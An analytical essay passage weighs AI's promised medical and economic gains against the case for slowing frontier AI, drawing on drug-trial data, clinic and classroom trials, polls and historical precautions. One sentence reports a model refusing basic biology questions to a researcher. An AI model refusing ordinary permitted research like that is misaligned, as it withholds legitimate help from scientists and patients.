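Even if AI can't make trials much shorter, it can make them more likely to succeed. Only 7.9 percent succeed today, so if researchers could recognize in advance every drug that was going to fail, the same number of trials would yield about twelve or thirteen times as many approved drugs. That is close to the tenfold speedup Amodei hopes for. Cures would also come sooner, because patients wouldn't have to wait through successive trials of drugs that fail before researchers test one that works.

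So far, AI has achieved only a small part of this. Boston Consulting Group estimates that an AI-designed drug has a 9–18% chance of reaching the market, up from 5–10%. All of the improvement is in Phase I. Jayanth reports in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* that the analysts expect better choices of targets to raise success rates in later phases too.

The ordinary Phase II results are also weaker evidence against AI than they look, because drugs that reached Phase II by 2025 came from systems that researchers used around 2020. Today's models are much better, but nobody will know how well their drugs work until the early 2030s. People who now judge AI medicine by its first two dozen molecules may be making the same mistake as skeptics who judged language models by their arithmetic in 2022 and were badly wrong within a year or so.

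But AI's greatest successes have come where a computer can check the answer. For this reason Kelsey Piper, Demsas's colleague, shares Pierson's skepticism about cancer in Demsas's article, though she expects AI to transform much else. On the Center for Humane Technology podcast, Emilia Javorsky says that medicine has already had an explosion of knowledge without a matching rise in approved treatments. She also says there are more scientists than laboratory benches for them, which suggests that a million virtual scientists might have to wait for lab space too.

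Amodei can answer that some of those scientists would find ways to need fewer lab benches. He may well be right in the long run, but his dates are harder to believe. A drug invented today that takes the median time in trials will reach patients around 2035, and most major diseases will need more than one attempt. His forecast requires trials to become several times faster within a few years, but in 2025 they became slower.

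### Which AI would a slowdown delay?

Javorsky says that today's medical progress comes from specialized systems, which scientists train on carefully chosen data to solve one problem. These systems read mammograms, predict whether a compound will be poisonous, or help a surgeon see whether any tumor remains. The most famous, AlphaFold, works quite differently from a chatbot. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) found that purpose-built biology tools still outperform large models trained on broad biological data at specific tasks. If specialized systems will bring the cures, people could stop the race to superintelligence and lose very little.

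This is a good argument about the AI of the past ten years, but general and specialized AI are becoming hard to separate. In Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026), a general-purpose model rewrote the code of more than 30 specialized biology models in under four weeks and made them run about four times as fast. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) launched a model for biologists, and OpenAI says a later version gets its coding and tool use from the general model GPT-5.5. Slowing general models would therefore slow some specialized ones as well. Amodei's forecast depends on a "virtual biologist" that chooses the experiments and invents the methods, not on tools that analyze data, and only a very capable general model could do that work.

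How much an AI slowdown would set back medicine depends on the proposal. The 2023 letter asked laboratories to pause models more powerful than GPT-4, which would not have affected AlphaFold. AlphaFold also shows how slowly a breakthrough can reach patients. It could predict most protein structures accurately by the end of 2020, and Isomorphic Labs, which Google created to turn it into medicines, was planning to have its first drugs in trials by the end of 2026, according to Huxiu's *AI公司竞相布局生命科学* (2026), an article from a Chinese business site.

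Pacing would delay the next models but leave the current ones available, and drug companies have barely begun to use those. Bristol Myers Squibb, the largest of Anthropic's six partners, won't expand its work with Claude until 2027. At first, patients would therefore probably notice less than the few months' delay Lifland estimates, though better models would still arrive later than they could have.

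A ban on superintelligence would delay medical progress far more, because it would rule out the virtual biologist while it lasted. It need not rule out today's methods. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest supervising any group of more than about eight of the best chips of 2024. When Anthropic let Claude design proteins with specialized tools, it allowed up to 2,500 hours of chip time for each target. Eight such chips could supply that in 13 days.

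Safety rules can also delay medical research without slowing AI development, as Pierson found when Fable 5 refused to answer basic biology questions. Anthropic has since opened a program that gives trusted institutions its strongest models with looser restrictions for legitimate research. This reduces the harm that caution does to patients more directly than speeding up the next model would.

### Deaths per year of delay

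Slowing AI can delay new treatments even when clinical trials are the bottleneck. If a new model finds a drug in 2030 and the trials take eight years, patients get the drug in 2038. If the model arrives a year later, they get it in 2039. So the length of trials doesn't show that slowing AI would do patients almost no harm, as people who stress the bottleneck sometimes conclude.

Patients lose less than the full year only if something other than AI would have delayed the drug anyway. If there are not enough hospitals, volunteers and money to test all the promising drugs that already exist, a new one would have spent part of that year waiting. Slow enrollment and the shortage of laboratory benches that Javorsky describes suggest that such waits happen, though nobody has measured how much of a delay in AI they would offset.

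A rough estimate of the deaths from a slowdown is

deaths = 62 million × share of deaths AI prevents × years of delay × part of the delay that reaches patients

It rests on these assumptions:

- Without AI, 62 million people would go on dying each year.
- Frontier AI eventually prevents a fixed share of those deaths, and everyone who needs the treatments gets them.
- A death counts as prevented even if the person dies of something else a few years later.
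- The slowdown makes the benefits later but no smaller, and has no effect on the risk of catastrophe.

The cures don't have to come all at once. If they arrive gradually over 30 years, a one-year slowdown moves the whole process back by a year, and the total loss is still one year of the final benefit. These are the deaths from a one-year slowdown:

| Share of deaths AI eventually prevents | All of the delay reaches patients | Half of it does | A tenth of it does |
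|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 620,000 | 310,000 | 62,000 |
| 10% | 6.2 million | 3.1 million | 620,000 |
| 50% | 31 million | 15.5 million | 3.1 million |

The top row would suit someone who expects AI to produce a few good drugs and little else. Ten percent is not a high guess for the long run. Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, about 16 percent of all deaths, so Amodei's forecast for cancer alone would exceed that guess. His whole list would probably exceed 50 percent. By his own forecast, the extra year or two he wants could mean between 31 and 62 million more deaths if all of the delay reached patients.

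These numbers support the accelerationists on one point, that even a short slowdown could lead to many deaths. If AI eventually prevents 10 percent of deaths and half of any delay reaches patients, a three-month delay would lead to about 775,000 additional deaths, and a ten-year ban would lead to 31 million.

But the slowdown is meant to lower the risk of a catastrophe that would kill about eight billion people. In the worst case in the table, a one-year slowdown would save more living people than it lost if it cut that risk by 0.4 percentage points. If AI would prevent 10 percent of deaths, a cut of less than 0.1 percentage points would be enough. If the slowdown didn't reduce the risk at all, no lives saved would offset the deaths in the table.

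By the same formula, cutting a year of gaps and paperwork from clinical trials would save as many people as a one-year AI slowdown would lose if it delayed treatments by the full year. It would also speed up drugs developed without AI. People who want AI slowed down could campaign for faster trials too.

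## Would the poor gain from speed, and who may take the risk for them?

Estimates of the deaths from slowing AI usually assume that everyone who needs a new treatment gets it, but poor people often don't. Techno-optimists can turn this into an argument for speed. A family in London already has a doctor and a decent school, so it loses little by waiting for AI. A family in Nairobi may have neither, and an AI assistant that costs a few cents could do more for it than a new drug it could never afford. If so, caution benefits comfortable people and harms the poor.

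### Clinics, classrooms and the monsoon

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors for every 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in rich countries. In Kenya, clinical officers do much of a doctor's work after three years of training and a year as supervised interns. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, gave some of its officers AI Consult, an assistant that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It reads their notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red light. If the light is red, the officer has to read the advice before continuing. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one officer, Njeri, credits the tool with helping her find an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed.

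*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Most of the researchers work for Penda or OpenAI, but independent doctors assessed the visits for errors. Officers who had the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Their patients hardly seemed to benefit, though. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of them said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3 percent of the other patients, a difference that chance could easily explain.

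A randomized trial then tested the tool more strictly. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, but the true effect could plausibly range from 13 prevented to one caused.

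The tool improved diagnoses and treatment plans, and the model cost four cents per patient. If it prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, preventing each one would cost about eight dollars in model fees, which would be a bargain. Nobody knows yet whether it saves lives. Only six patients died during the trial, and the researchers think it would take more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays.

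The evidence from schools is more encouraging. In Sierra Leone, Google and its partner Fab AI randomly chose half of 48 mathematics classes to use Gemini in two lessons a week for eight weeks, with two pupils sharing each device. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google & Fab AI, 2026) reports that these classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. That is more than a year of typical progress in a poor country. Google was testing its own product, but an outside company set the examinations. The estimate is imprecise, and the margin of error runs from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations.

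Stronger pupils gained the most. By the report's figures, a pupil one standard deviation below the average gained about 0.06, so the children who most needed help got very little.

The largest project was in India, where the agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers AI forecasts of the 2025 monsoon, up to four weeks ahead. The rains reached the south early and then stopped advancing for nearly three weeks, as forecast. In the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, the economist Michael Kremer, who helps direct the research behind the project, estimates that farmers probably gain more than $100 for each dollar the government spends. When he gave that estimate, the researchers had not yet surveyed how many farmers read the messages or acted on them.

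An earlier trial gives some reason to believe him. In 2022, researchers gave a different long-range forecast to farmers in 100 villages in the state of Telangana. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they expected planted 22 percent less land, while those who learned that the rains would come earlier planted 21 percent more. Food consumption per person rose by 7 percent compared with villages that got no forecast.

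### Faster models or wider use?

The Indian forecasts depend little on the race for superintelligence, and a pause in training frontier models would not have stopped them. They combine a century of rainfall records with open weather models from Google and a European forecasting center, and such models can run on a desktop computer. Pedram Hassanzadeh, a leader of the project, says in *India’s AI monsoon predictions inspire investment* that existing methods need resources to produce forecasts and deliver them on a large scale.

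In Kenya, the AI's advice was already mostly good. Experts who reviewed 1,000 red alerts for Agweyu and colleagues rated 92 percent of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Yet officers followed the advice fully in only a fifth of cases and ignored it in almost a quarter. A better model would not by itself make officers follow its advice. Korom and colleagues say the main bottleneck in medical AI is now the difficulty of putting models to use, rather than the models themselves. A few years earlier, Penda had raised compliance with national treatment guidelines from 40 percent to over 90 percent within a year, using simple reminders in its software and other improvements that involved no AI.

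Most poor people don't use AI. According to *The Next Great Divergence*, a report by the United Nations Development Programme, only about 5 percent of people in many poor countries use AI tools, compared with two in three in some rich ones. Raising that share to 50 percent with today's models might do as much good as making the models ten times as useful to the few who already use them.

Accelerationists can reasonably reply that cheap models descend from expensive ones. GPT-4o was OpenAI's flagship when it appeared in May 2024, and a year later a clinic in Nairobi could use it for four cents a patient. Penda needed a model that answered quickly, and progress at the frontier makes quick models better. Pupils in the Sierra Leone trial got frontier models with hardly any lag. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the strongest models in the world, and switched to Gemini 3 Pro when Google released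 it partway through the trial. Better models may also reach more people, for instance by talking fluently with those who can't read.

So a long halt at the frontier would eventually hurt poor countries. A slowdown of a few months would hurt them much less, because the cheap models of the next year or two will be based on frontier models that already exist, and most clinics and schools haven't yet started using even older models. Better models won't solve every problem either. Google & Fab AI write that large gains for weaker pupils "will not come for free" from more capable AI, and they expect motivation and reading to be the main obstacles.

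### Growth and the work that poor countries sell

The case for speed may be stronger for incomes than for health care. UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) reports that AI could raise economic growth in Asia and the Pacific by around 2 percentage points a year. If a slowdown delayed this by a year, incomes would be about 2 percent lower than otherwise for as long as the boost lasted. Someone who lives on three dollars a day would lose six cents a day. That would matter far more to her than a 2 percent loss would to an engineer in Stockholm, so she can reasonably accept more risk for the sake of growth than he would.

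This assumes that she gets her share. UNDP fears that she won't, because countries with good connectivity, skills and computing power will take most of the gains. Khaleej Times' *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns* (2025) reports that UNDP economist Philip Schellekens expects "a new era of rising inequality between countries" after fifty years in which poorer countries had been catching up. But a widening gap doesn't have to make anyone poorer, since poor countries could grow faster than they do now while rich ones grow faster still.

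Poor countries would lose income if AI took over the work they sell abroad. India and the Philippines sell programming, bookkeeping and call-center services to foreign companies, and AI can increasingly do all three. If a bank in Ohio replaces its call center in Manila with software, the bank and the AI company share the savings, and the workers in Manila lose their wages. Cheaper tutoring and medical advice might make up for this loss, but the gains may go to different people.

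The threat to these jobs weakens the claim that speed is good for the poor, but it isn't a strong argument for AI caution. Today's models can already do much of the work, so a pause in building better ones would only give people more time to prepare. UNDP asks governments for better connections, training and safeguards, and says that with these "divergence is not inevitable".

### What people say they want

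Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, offers only weak evidence that caution about AI is a luxury of rich countries. It found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI on average, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. But region is only a rough guide to wealth, since Asia includes Japan and Singapore. The excitement was also about products and services that use AI, and someone can like a translation app and still fear superintelligence. Ipsos notes that many people are both excited and nervous. Its international surveys also rely mostly on online panels, which leave out most of the very poor.

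The divide looks less simple in a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, including some in sub-Saharan Africa. *How People Around the World View AI* found that overall more people were concerned than excited about AI.

American pollsters have asked more directly about speed. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll, published in October 2026, in which 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right, and 8 percent said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that almost the same share said AI was advancing too quickly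 in February. Only 2 percent said "too slowly" in that poll, which let people answer that they weren't sure. YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) found that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents thought AI was advancing too quickly.

These polls measure unease about AI as a whole. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. A person with that worry may well answer "too fast", but a pause in training the largest models would do little to protect his job. These questions about pace also left out the downsides of a slowdown.

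Fox News did ask voters to choose, and eight in ten preferred a careful approach that managed the risks, while two in ten chose rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. But few people like to oppose being careful, and the downside of caution in the question was losing ground to China, not waiting longer for a cure. To learn whether people want AI slowed down, a pollster would have to ask how many months they would wait for a given reduction in risk, and ask it in Nairobi and Dhaka as well as in Minnesota. The existing polls do make it hard to claim that only a small elite in the United States favors caution, although nearly every American is well off by the standards of rural Sierra Leone.

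### Häggström's taxi

Olle Häggström thinks AI companies need the public's permission, whatever the benefits. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he imagines that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to rise for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car, so you would of course refuse.

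Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who was then about to release GPT-5. A new AI model can do much more good than saving five minutes, but it may endanger eight billion people instead of four, and nobody can calculate the odds. Unlike Altman, the driver also asked the people at risk. OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's paper, and no catastrophe followed. That doesn't prove the risk was acceptable, just as landing safely wouldn't prove that the driver's jump was.

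No activity is perfectly safe, so Häggström needs a limit on acceptable risk that is above zero. He borrows the term "Faust parameter" from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who uses it for the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept, and who puts his own at 2 percent. Häggström won't name a figure, but he thinks the present danger is far above his limit. He also warns against applying the limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. People who agreed to one release would not have agreed to the whole series.

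Doctors must get a patient's informed consent before they operate, but Häggström admits that large engineering projects can't follow the same rule, because technological progress would stop if every person on Earth had a veto. He asks instead for the population's collective consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He saw no such elections in 2025. Data centers did become an issue in the American midterm campaigns of 2026, but voting on them hardly amounts to consenting to a risk of extinction.

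The blogger Nicholas Decker objects in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that everybody endangers other people without asking. A driver may run somebody over on the way to work, and anyone who talks to a neighbor may give him the flu. Decker concludes that the fact that AI exposes others to risk can't settle the argument, and that we have to discuss the numbers. His objection refutes a ban on all risk, but Häggström doesn't want such a ban. Driving is also a poor comparison, because drivers face much the same risk from one another, most people gain from the roads, and elected governments set the rules. Nobody has agreed on anything similar for superintelligence. But Decker is right that the need for consent depends on the size of the risk, so someone who thinks the danger from AI is one in a billion has no more reason to ask permission than someone crossing the street.

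### Did the poor agree to wait?

Accelerationists can turn Häggström's argument around. Nobody has asked a sick child in Nairobi whether she agrees to wait for better medicine.

Suppose one passenger in the taxi is bleeding badly and may die if the car waits for the bridge. He has an excellent reason to want the jump, and the others may agree for his sake. But if they refuse, the driver must either risk their lives without their consent or wait against the wishes of the injured man, who may die as a result. Giving every passenger a veto would rule out both choices.

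The two complaints still aren't quite equal. We normally need people's permission to endanger them, but not to withhold a benefit they never had. A drug company doesn't ask patients before it abandons a drug. A government does need democratic authority to stop other people from building AI, but it needs the same kind of authority for any law that keeps a medicine off the market, and individual patients can't veto those laws.

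One weakness of majority consent, which should trouble supporters of caution, is that the healthy majority can outvote the dying and may be too willing to let them wait. In a worldwide vote, people in poorer countries would at least have a majority, since they make up more than four-fifths of the world's population, but no such vote will happen soon. A few companies and governments, mostly in the United States and China, will decide how fast AI develops. A mother in Nairobi has no say in whether they race or pause, so neither accelerationists nor advocates of caution can claim that she chose them to speak for her.

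People who lose from a delay can be compensated, which is impossible after a catastrophe that kills everyone. At four cents a patient, GPT-4o could check a billion clinic visits for $40 million, though computers, software and training would cost much more. If rich countries slowed frontier AI development and paid to spread the tools that already work, many poor people might end up better off than they would have from the race alone. But the poor could fairly complain that comfortable people had made them wait if those countries slowed development and spent nothing.

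## How often has caution about a new technology turned out to be excessive?

Economists have counted deaths from caution about older technologies, though nobody can yet do the same for slowing AI. Techno-optimists rest much of their case on such examples, above all nuclear power. Andreessen calls the failure to build more of it "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime".

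Andreessen's claim that the precautionary principle began as a weapon against nuclear power is wrong. One of the first uses of the principle, known in West Germany as *Vorsorgeprinzip* (principle of foresight), was the clean air law of 1974, which required factory owners to limit their emissions before anyone had proved they did harm. In 1992 most of the world's governments endorsed a version of the principle in the Rio Declaration. The best evidence for Andreessen is West Germany's Atomic Energy Act of 1959, which already required operators to take precautions against damage, but its first stated purpose was to promote nuclear energy. The German Green Party, which the libertarian Cato Institute traces to the anti-nuclear movement, began only in 1980, six years after the clean air law.

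Fear did later hold nuclear power back. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, cites a count of 409 reactors opened in the 32 years before the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and only 194 in the three decades after. But money mattered too. By late 1975, more than three years before the accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities had put off 122 of the 191 reactors they were planning or building. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, mainly blame inflation, the cost of borrowing and weak demand for electricity. France built many reactors in the 1970s out of a different kind of caution, because it didn't want to depend on imported energy.

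### Closing nuclear plants after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and within 14 months Japan had stopped all its reactors. Power companies had to burn imported fuel instead, which made electricity more expensive. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) estimates how many people died because of the higher prices. Prices rose most in the regions that had relied most on nuclear power. They rose by 38 percent in the Tokyo region, which had got 28 percent of its electricity from nuclear plants, and by 15 percent in Chugoku, in the west, which had got only 3 percent.

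The government had to approve each increase, so prices rose at different times in different regions, which let the economists separate the effect of price from the disaster's other effects. After an increase, households in Japan's 21 largest cities used less electricity, particularly in winter, and very cold weather killed more people. Neidell and colleagues estimate at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014. Those cities have 28 percent of Japan's population, so if other places responded similarly, the national figure was over 4,500. That figure excludes any deaths from the smoke of the extra fuel.

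*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* compares the deaths from the nuclear shutdown after Fukushima with a projected 130 eventual deaths from the accident's radiation and about 1,232 from the evacuation. The evacuation was itself a precaution, although more people would have been exposed to radiation without it. The shutdown could save lives only by preventing further accidents. To prevent as many deaths as it caused, it would have had to stop more than three accidents as deadly as Fukushima in four years. A few months of inspections were easy to defend in 2011, when nobody knew whether other plants had the same weakness, but years without nuclear power are much harder to defend.

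Although Germany faced no tsunami risk, it closed eight of its 17 reactors at once after Fukushima and had closed ten by 2017. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) used hourly data and machine learning to predict what each power plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had mostly filled the gap. They estimated the cost at $12 billion a year, more than 70 percent of it from deaths caused by dirtier air. World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* puts those deaths at about 1,100 a year. In the journal version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion, so the death toll is probably lower as well. They still concluded that the phase-out could look worthwhile only to someone who greatly overestimated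 the danger of an accident.

In a 2015 survey, more than 81 percent of Germans supported phasing out nuclear power. The Fukushima accident had been widely televised, while deaths from coal smoke go largely unnoticed.

These studies strongly support the techno-optimist case against closing working nuclear plants, but they are weaker evidence against strict rules for running them. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a forum post, applies the nuclear example to AI. A commenter on the post who had worked in regulation in both industries argues that public fear helped make nuclear power so safe. If so, some of the caution that critics call excessive helped produce the safety record they cite.

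### Drugs and golden rice

William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, made the term "drug lag" famous in the early 1970s by comparing the medicines on sale in the United States and Britain. Nearly four times as many drugs introduced between 1962 and 1971 were available only in Britain as were available only in the United States. Sam Peltzman found that the number of new American drugs fell from about 42 a year before the 1962 law to 16 after it, and he saw little evidence that the missing drugs would have been useless. New drugs became scarcer in other countries too, so the law can't have been the only cause of the decline. But drugs were equally hard to discover in Britain, so that difficulty can't explain why Americans waited longer for them.

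The drug lag, the delay that testing requirements add before new medicines reach patients, is evidence that a reasonable precaution can become too slow, but hardly anyone wants to abolish drug testing. In a reply to Andreessen's manifesto, the economist John Quiggin (2023) points out that most people want companies to prove a new medicine harmless in advance but would find the same demand absurd for a new restaurant menu. He takes this to show that the precautionary principle suits some fields and not others.

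Golden rice faced something closer to a total ban. Scientists added two genes to ordinary rice so that the grain contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. The scientists had a prototype in 1999, but for years no country let farmers grow it.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, treated approval of the rice as a choice between acting now and waiting for more information. They calculated that India's government would have to believe the rice carried hidden costs of at least $199 million a year for waiting to make sense. They estimate that the delay led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of healthy life in India over a decade, equivalent to 20,000 lives of 70 years each.

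That estimate assumes that farmers could have planted the rice in 2002, but critics replied that it wasn't ready. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, answer that experienced breeders had expected it to be ready by then and that regulation caused much of the delay. The rules made it expensive to develop several engineered lines at once, so breeders worked on one at a time. That is plausible, but plant breeding often runs late for reasons other than regulation, so I would treat 1.4 million as a high estimate.

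Greenpeace, which opposed the rice, also claimed in 2005 that a two-year-old would have to eat about three kilograms of it a day to get enough vitamin A, which turned out to be false. In a later trial, half a cup a day gave children aged six to eight about 60 percent of the vitamin A that China recommends. Opponents had a stronger argument when they said that other remedies exist, such as vitamin capsules. Wesseler and Zilberman agree that golden rice would be unnecessary if affordable alternatives reached everyone, but in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa they had not done so. The Philippines approved the rice for farmers in 2021, and a court there cancelled the permit in 2024.

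### Warnings that people ignored

The European Environment Agency, which advises the European Union, published the best-known collection of cases on the other side. The first volume, from 2001, has 14 case studies, mostly of hazards that governments were slow to act on. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added many more, including leaded gasoline, mercury and the pesticide DDT.

Asbestos is the standard example of too little caution. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported on its dangers in 1898. In 1906 a doctor told a government inquiry that factories now took much more care over the dust, so the disease was less likely to occur. He offered no evidence, and the industry kept growing for decades. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. According to CCCEP (2015), a British research centre on the economics of climate change, a ban in 1965 would have saved 34,000 Dutch lives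 and 41 billion guilders.

Several American workers who made the lead additive for gasoline died in 1924, and the manufacturer suspended sales the next year while a committee appointed by the Surgeon General investigated. The committee had about seven months and examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers. It found no good reason for a ban, but it warned that harm might take longer to appear and asked for more research. Sales resumed in 1926, and the government never paid for that research. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in 2021. The UN Environment Programme estimates that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year.

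### Counting the false alarms

The agency picked its cases to teach lessons, so they can't show how often warnings are right. Its editors knew this and invited industry representatives to send examples of needless precaution for the 2001 volume, but received none they considered suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched for such cases themselves.

Researchers collected 88 alarms that critics of regulation had called false, most of them from a few books and papers, and checked each against scientific reviews. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had imposed some measure and later evidence gave "high confidence" that the danger wasn't real. Four cases met that standard. In one, American regulators labeled saccharin as a cause of cancer in laboratory animals, although its effect on rats probably doesn't apply to people. In another, they were slow to allow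 food irradiation, which kills germs. In a third, the agriculture department had farmers plant extra corn against a blight that did little damage the second year.

Swine flu is the most instructive of the four. After a soldier at Fort Dix died in early 1976, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, saying "you ought to gamble on the side of caution". About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the program because some of them had developed a rare nerve disease. By mid-December officials knew of 107 cases and six deaths, though the vaccine had not necessarily caused them all. The epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the flu returned, but the committee never properly discussed this. Officials rushed out of caution, when waiting would have been safer. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision was defensible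 given what scientists knew at the time, so a false alarm doesn't prove that the caution was excessive.

Of the other 84 cases, about a third were real dangers, such as acid rain, and another third were still uncertain. Most of the rest were alarms that no government had acted on, or disputes in which critics had considered only part of the risk.

The four false positives are a minimum, and the definition excludes some of the techno-optimists' best examples, so the study doesn't show that 95 percent of alarms are true. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that Hansen's original study called risks "real" on questionable grounds, such as treating a claimed statistical association as a proven cause. The Scientific Alliance, a British lobby group, complained on Cambridge Network that the definition excludes campaigns that frighten the public without leading to regulation. The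 scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine doesn't count because health agencies kept recommending it, although many British parents refused it. Nuclear power doesn't count either, partly because the American halt in building reactors was never official. Scientists can also seldom be highly confident that something is harmless.

*Forecasting global climate change* (2015), a paper skeptical of global warming, reaches the opposite conclusion. It lists 26 environmental alarms over two centuries, 23 of which led to government action, and calls all 26 false. The apparent rate of false alarms therefore depends heavily on who draws up the list.

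The sociologist Allan Mazur avoided some of this problem by using a list that another researcher had compiled by 1977. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes how he checked the outcomes of the 31 public controversies on the list, which dated from 1948 to 1971. Eighteen warnings were valid and 13 were not. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution were more often valid than those from officials or campaigners. Heavily publicized warnings were no more or less likely to be valid than others.

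Many warnings about AI come from leading researchers, which makes their source respectable by Mazur's standard. But most of these warnings are forecasts about systems that don't exist yet, whereas a typical warning on his list concerned a substance people were already using. His 31 cases are also too few to give a reliable rate of false alarms, and they can't include a technology that caused human extinction, because no one would have survived to record it.

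### What the records leave out

A precaution that works can look unnecessary, because the harm it was meant to prevent doesn't happen. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer. CHE (2013), an American network on health and the environment, cites a UN estimate that the phase-out prevents 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. If nobody had measured the ozone layer, critics might now count the warning about CFCs as a false alarm.

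Benefits lost through caution are also missing from the historical record. Neidell and colleagues could measure the harm from closing Japan's reactors only because they had prices and death records from before and after. Nobody has such records for a medicine that no company developed. The historical record therefore probably understates both the disasters and the benefits that caution prevented, and there is no way to tell which omission is larger.

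The rate of false alarms would not by itself show whether caution is worthwhile. If nine warnings in ten are false, acting on all ten is still worthwhile when the one real disaster would cost more than ten times as much as each precaution. Precautions vary widely in cost, from a label on saccharin to a nuclear phase-out that costs billions every year.

### The gene-splicing pause of 1974

The closest precedent for a short pause in research began in July 1974, when the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. The group feared that bacteria carrying genes for antibiotic resistance, or genes from tumor viruses, might escape and spread. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume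 most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as no sign of the feared danger appeared.

The pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months and did little harm. Researchers got bacteria to make human insulin in 1978, and patients could use it from 1982. The rules that followed the pause were more of a burden, and a Harvard team had to take its insulin experiments to a high-security laboratory in England to comply with them. James Watson, who had signed Paul Berg's letter calling for the pause, came to regard the episode as a mistake. The danger does seem to have been imaginary, but Berg's group couldn't have known that in 1974.

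Accelerationists can fairly answer that AI is much harder to pause. Berg needed the cooperation of relatively few academic laboratories, and there was hardly any biotechnology industry to object. AI companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars and suspect one another of cheating.

### When caution cost too much, and how AI compares

Caution did the most harm when it blocked a technology that would have replaced something worse. Germany gave up nuclear power and burned coal instead, which polluted the air. Bans on CFCs and asbestos did less harm because manufacturers had substitutes, and excessive caution about food irradiation hardly hurt shoppers because good hygiene did much the same job. The OECD says that real precaution about nuclear power has to take account of the risks of other energy sources.

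An accelerationist will say that slowing AI leaves people to die of disease, much as abandoning nuclear power left them to die from coal pollution, and that sick people have no substitute for a cure that doesn't exist. The cautious can reply that a slowdown leaves today's models and medical tools in use, so it is more like postponing a new kind of reactor than closing the old ones. The cautious have the stronger argument for a delay of months, but the accelerationists' comparison becomes much more accurate over decades.

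It also matters how bad the worst case could be. A reactor accident can ruin a region, but the harm has a limit, and if golden rice had made people ill, governments could have told farmers to stop planting it. Advocates of caution argue that AI is different because it could kill everyone, so small errors in judging the danger matter far more. Accelerationists can point out that this harm exists only in forecasts and that Berg's colleagues also feared something that might spread without limit. That is a good reason not to treat a feared catastrophe as established. But biologists used contained experiments to learn that their fears were excessive, and researchers don't yet know how to contain a superintelligence while they test it.

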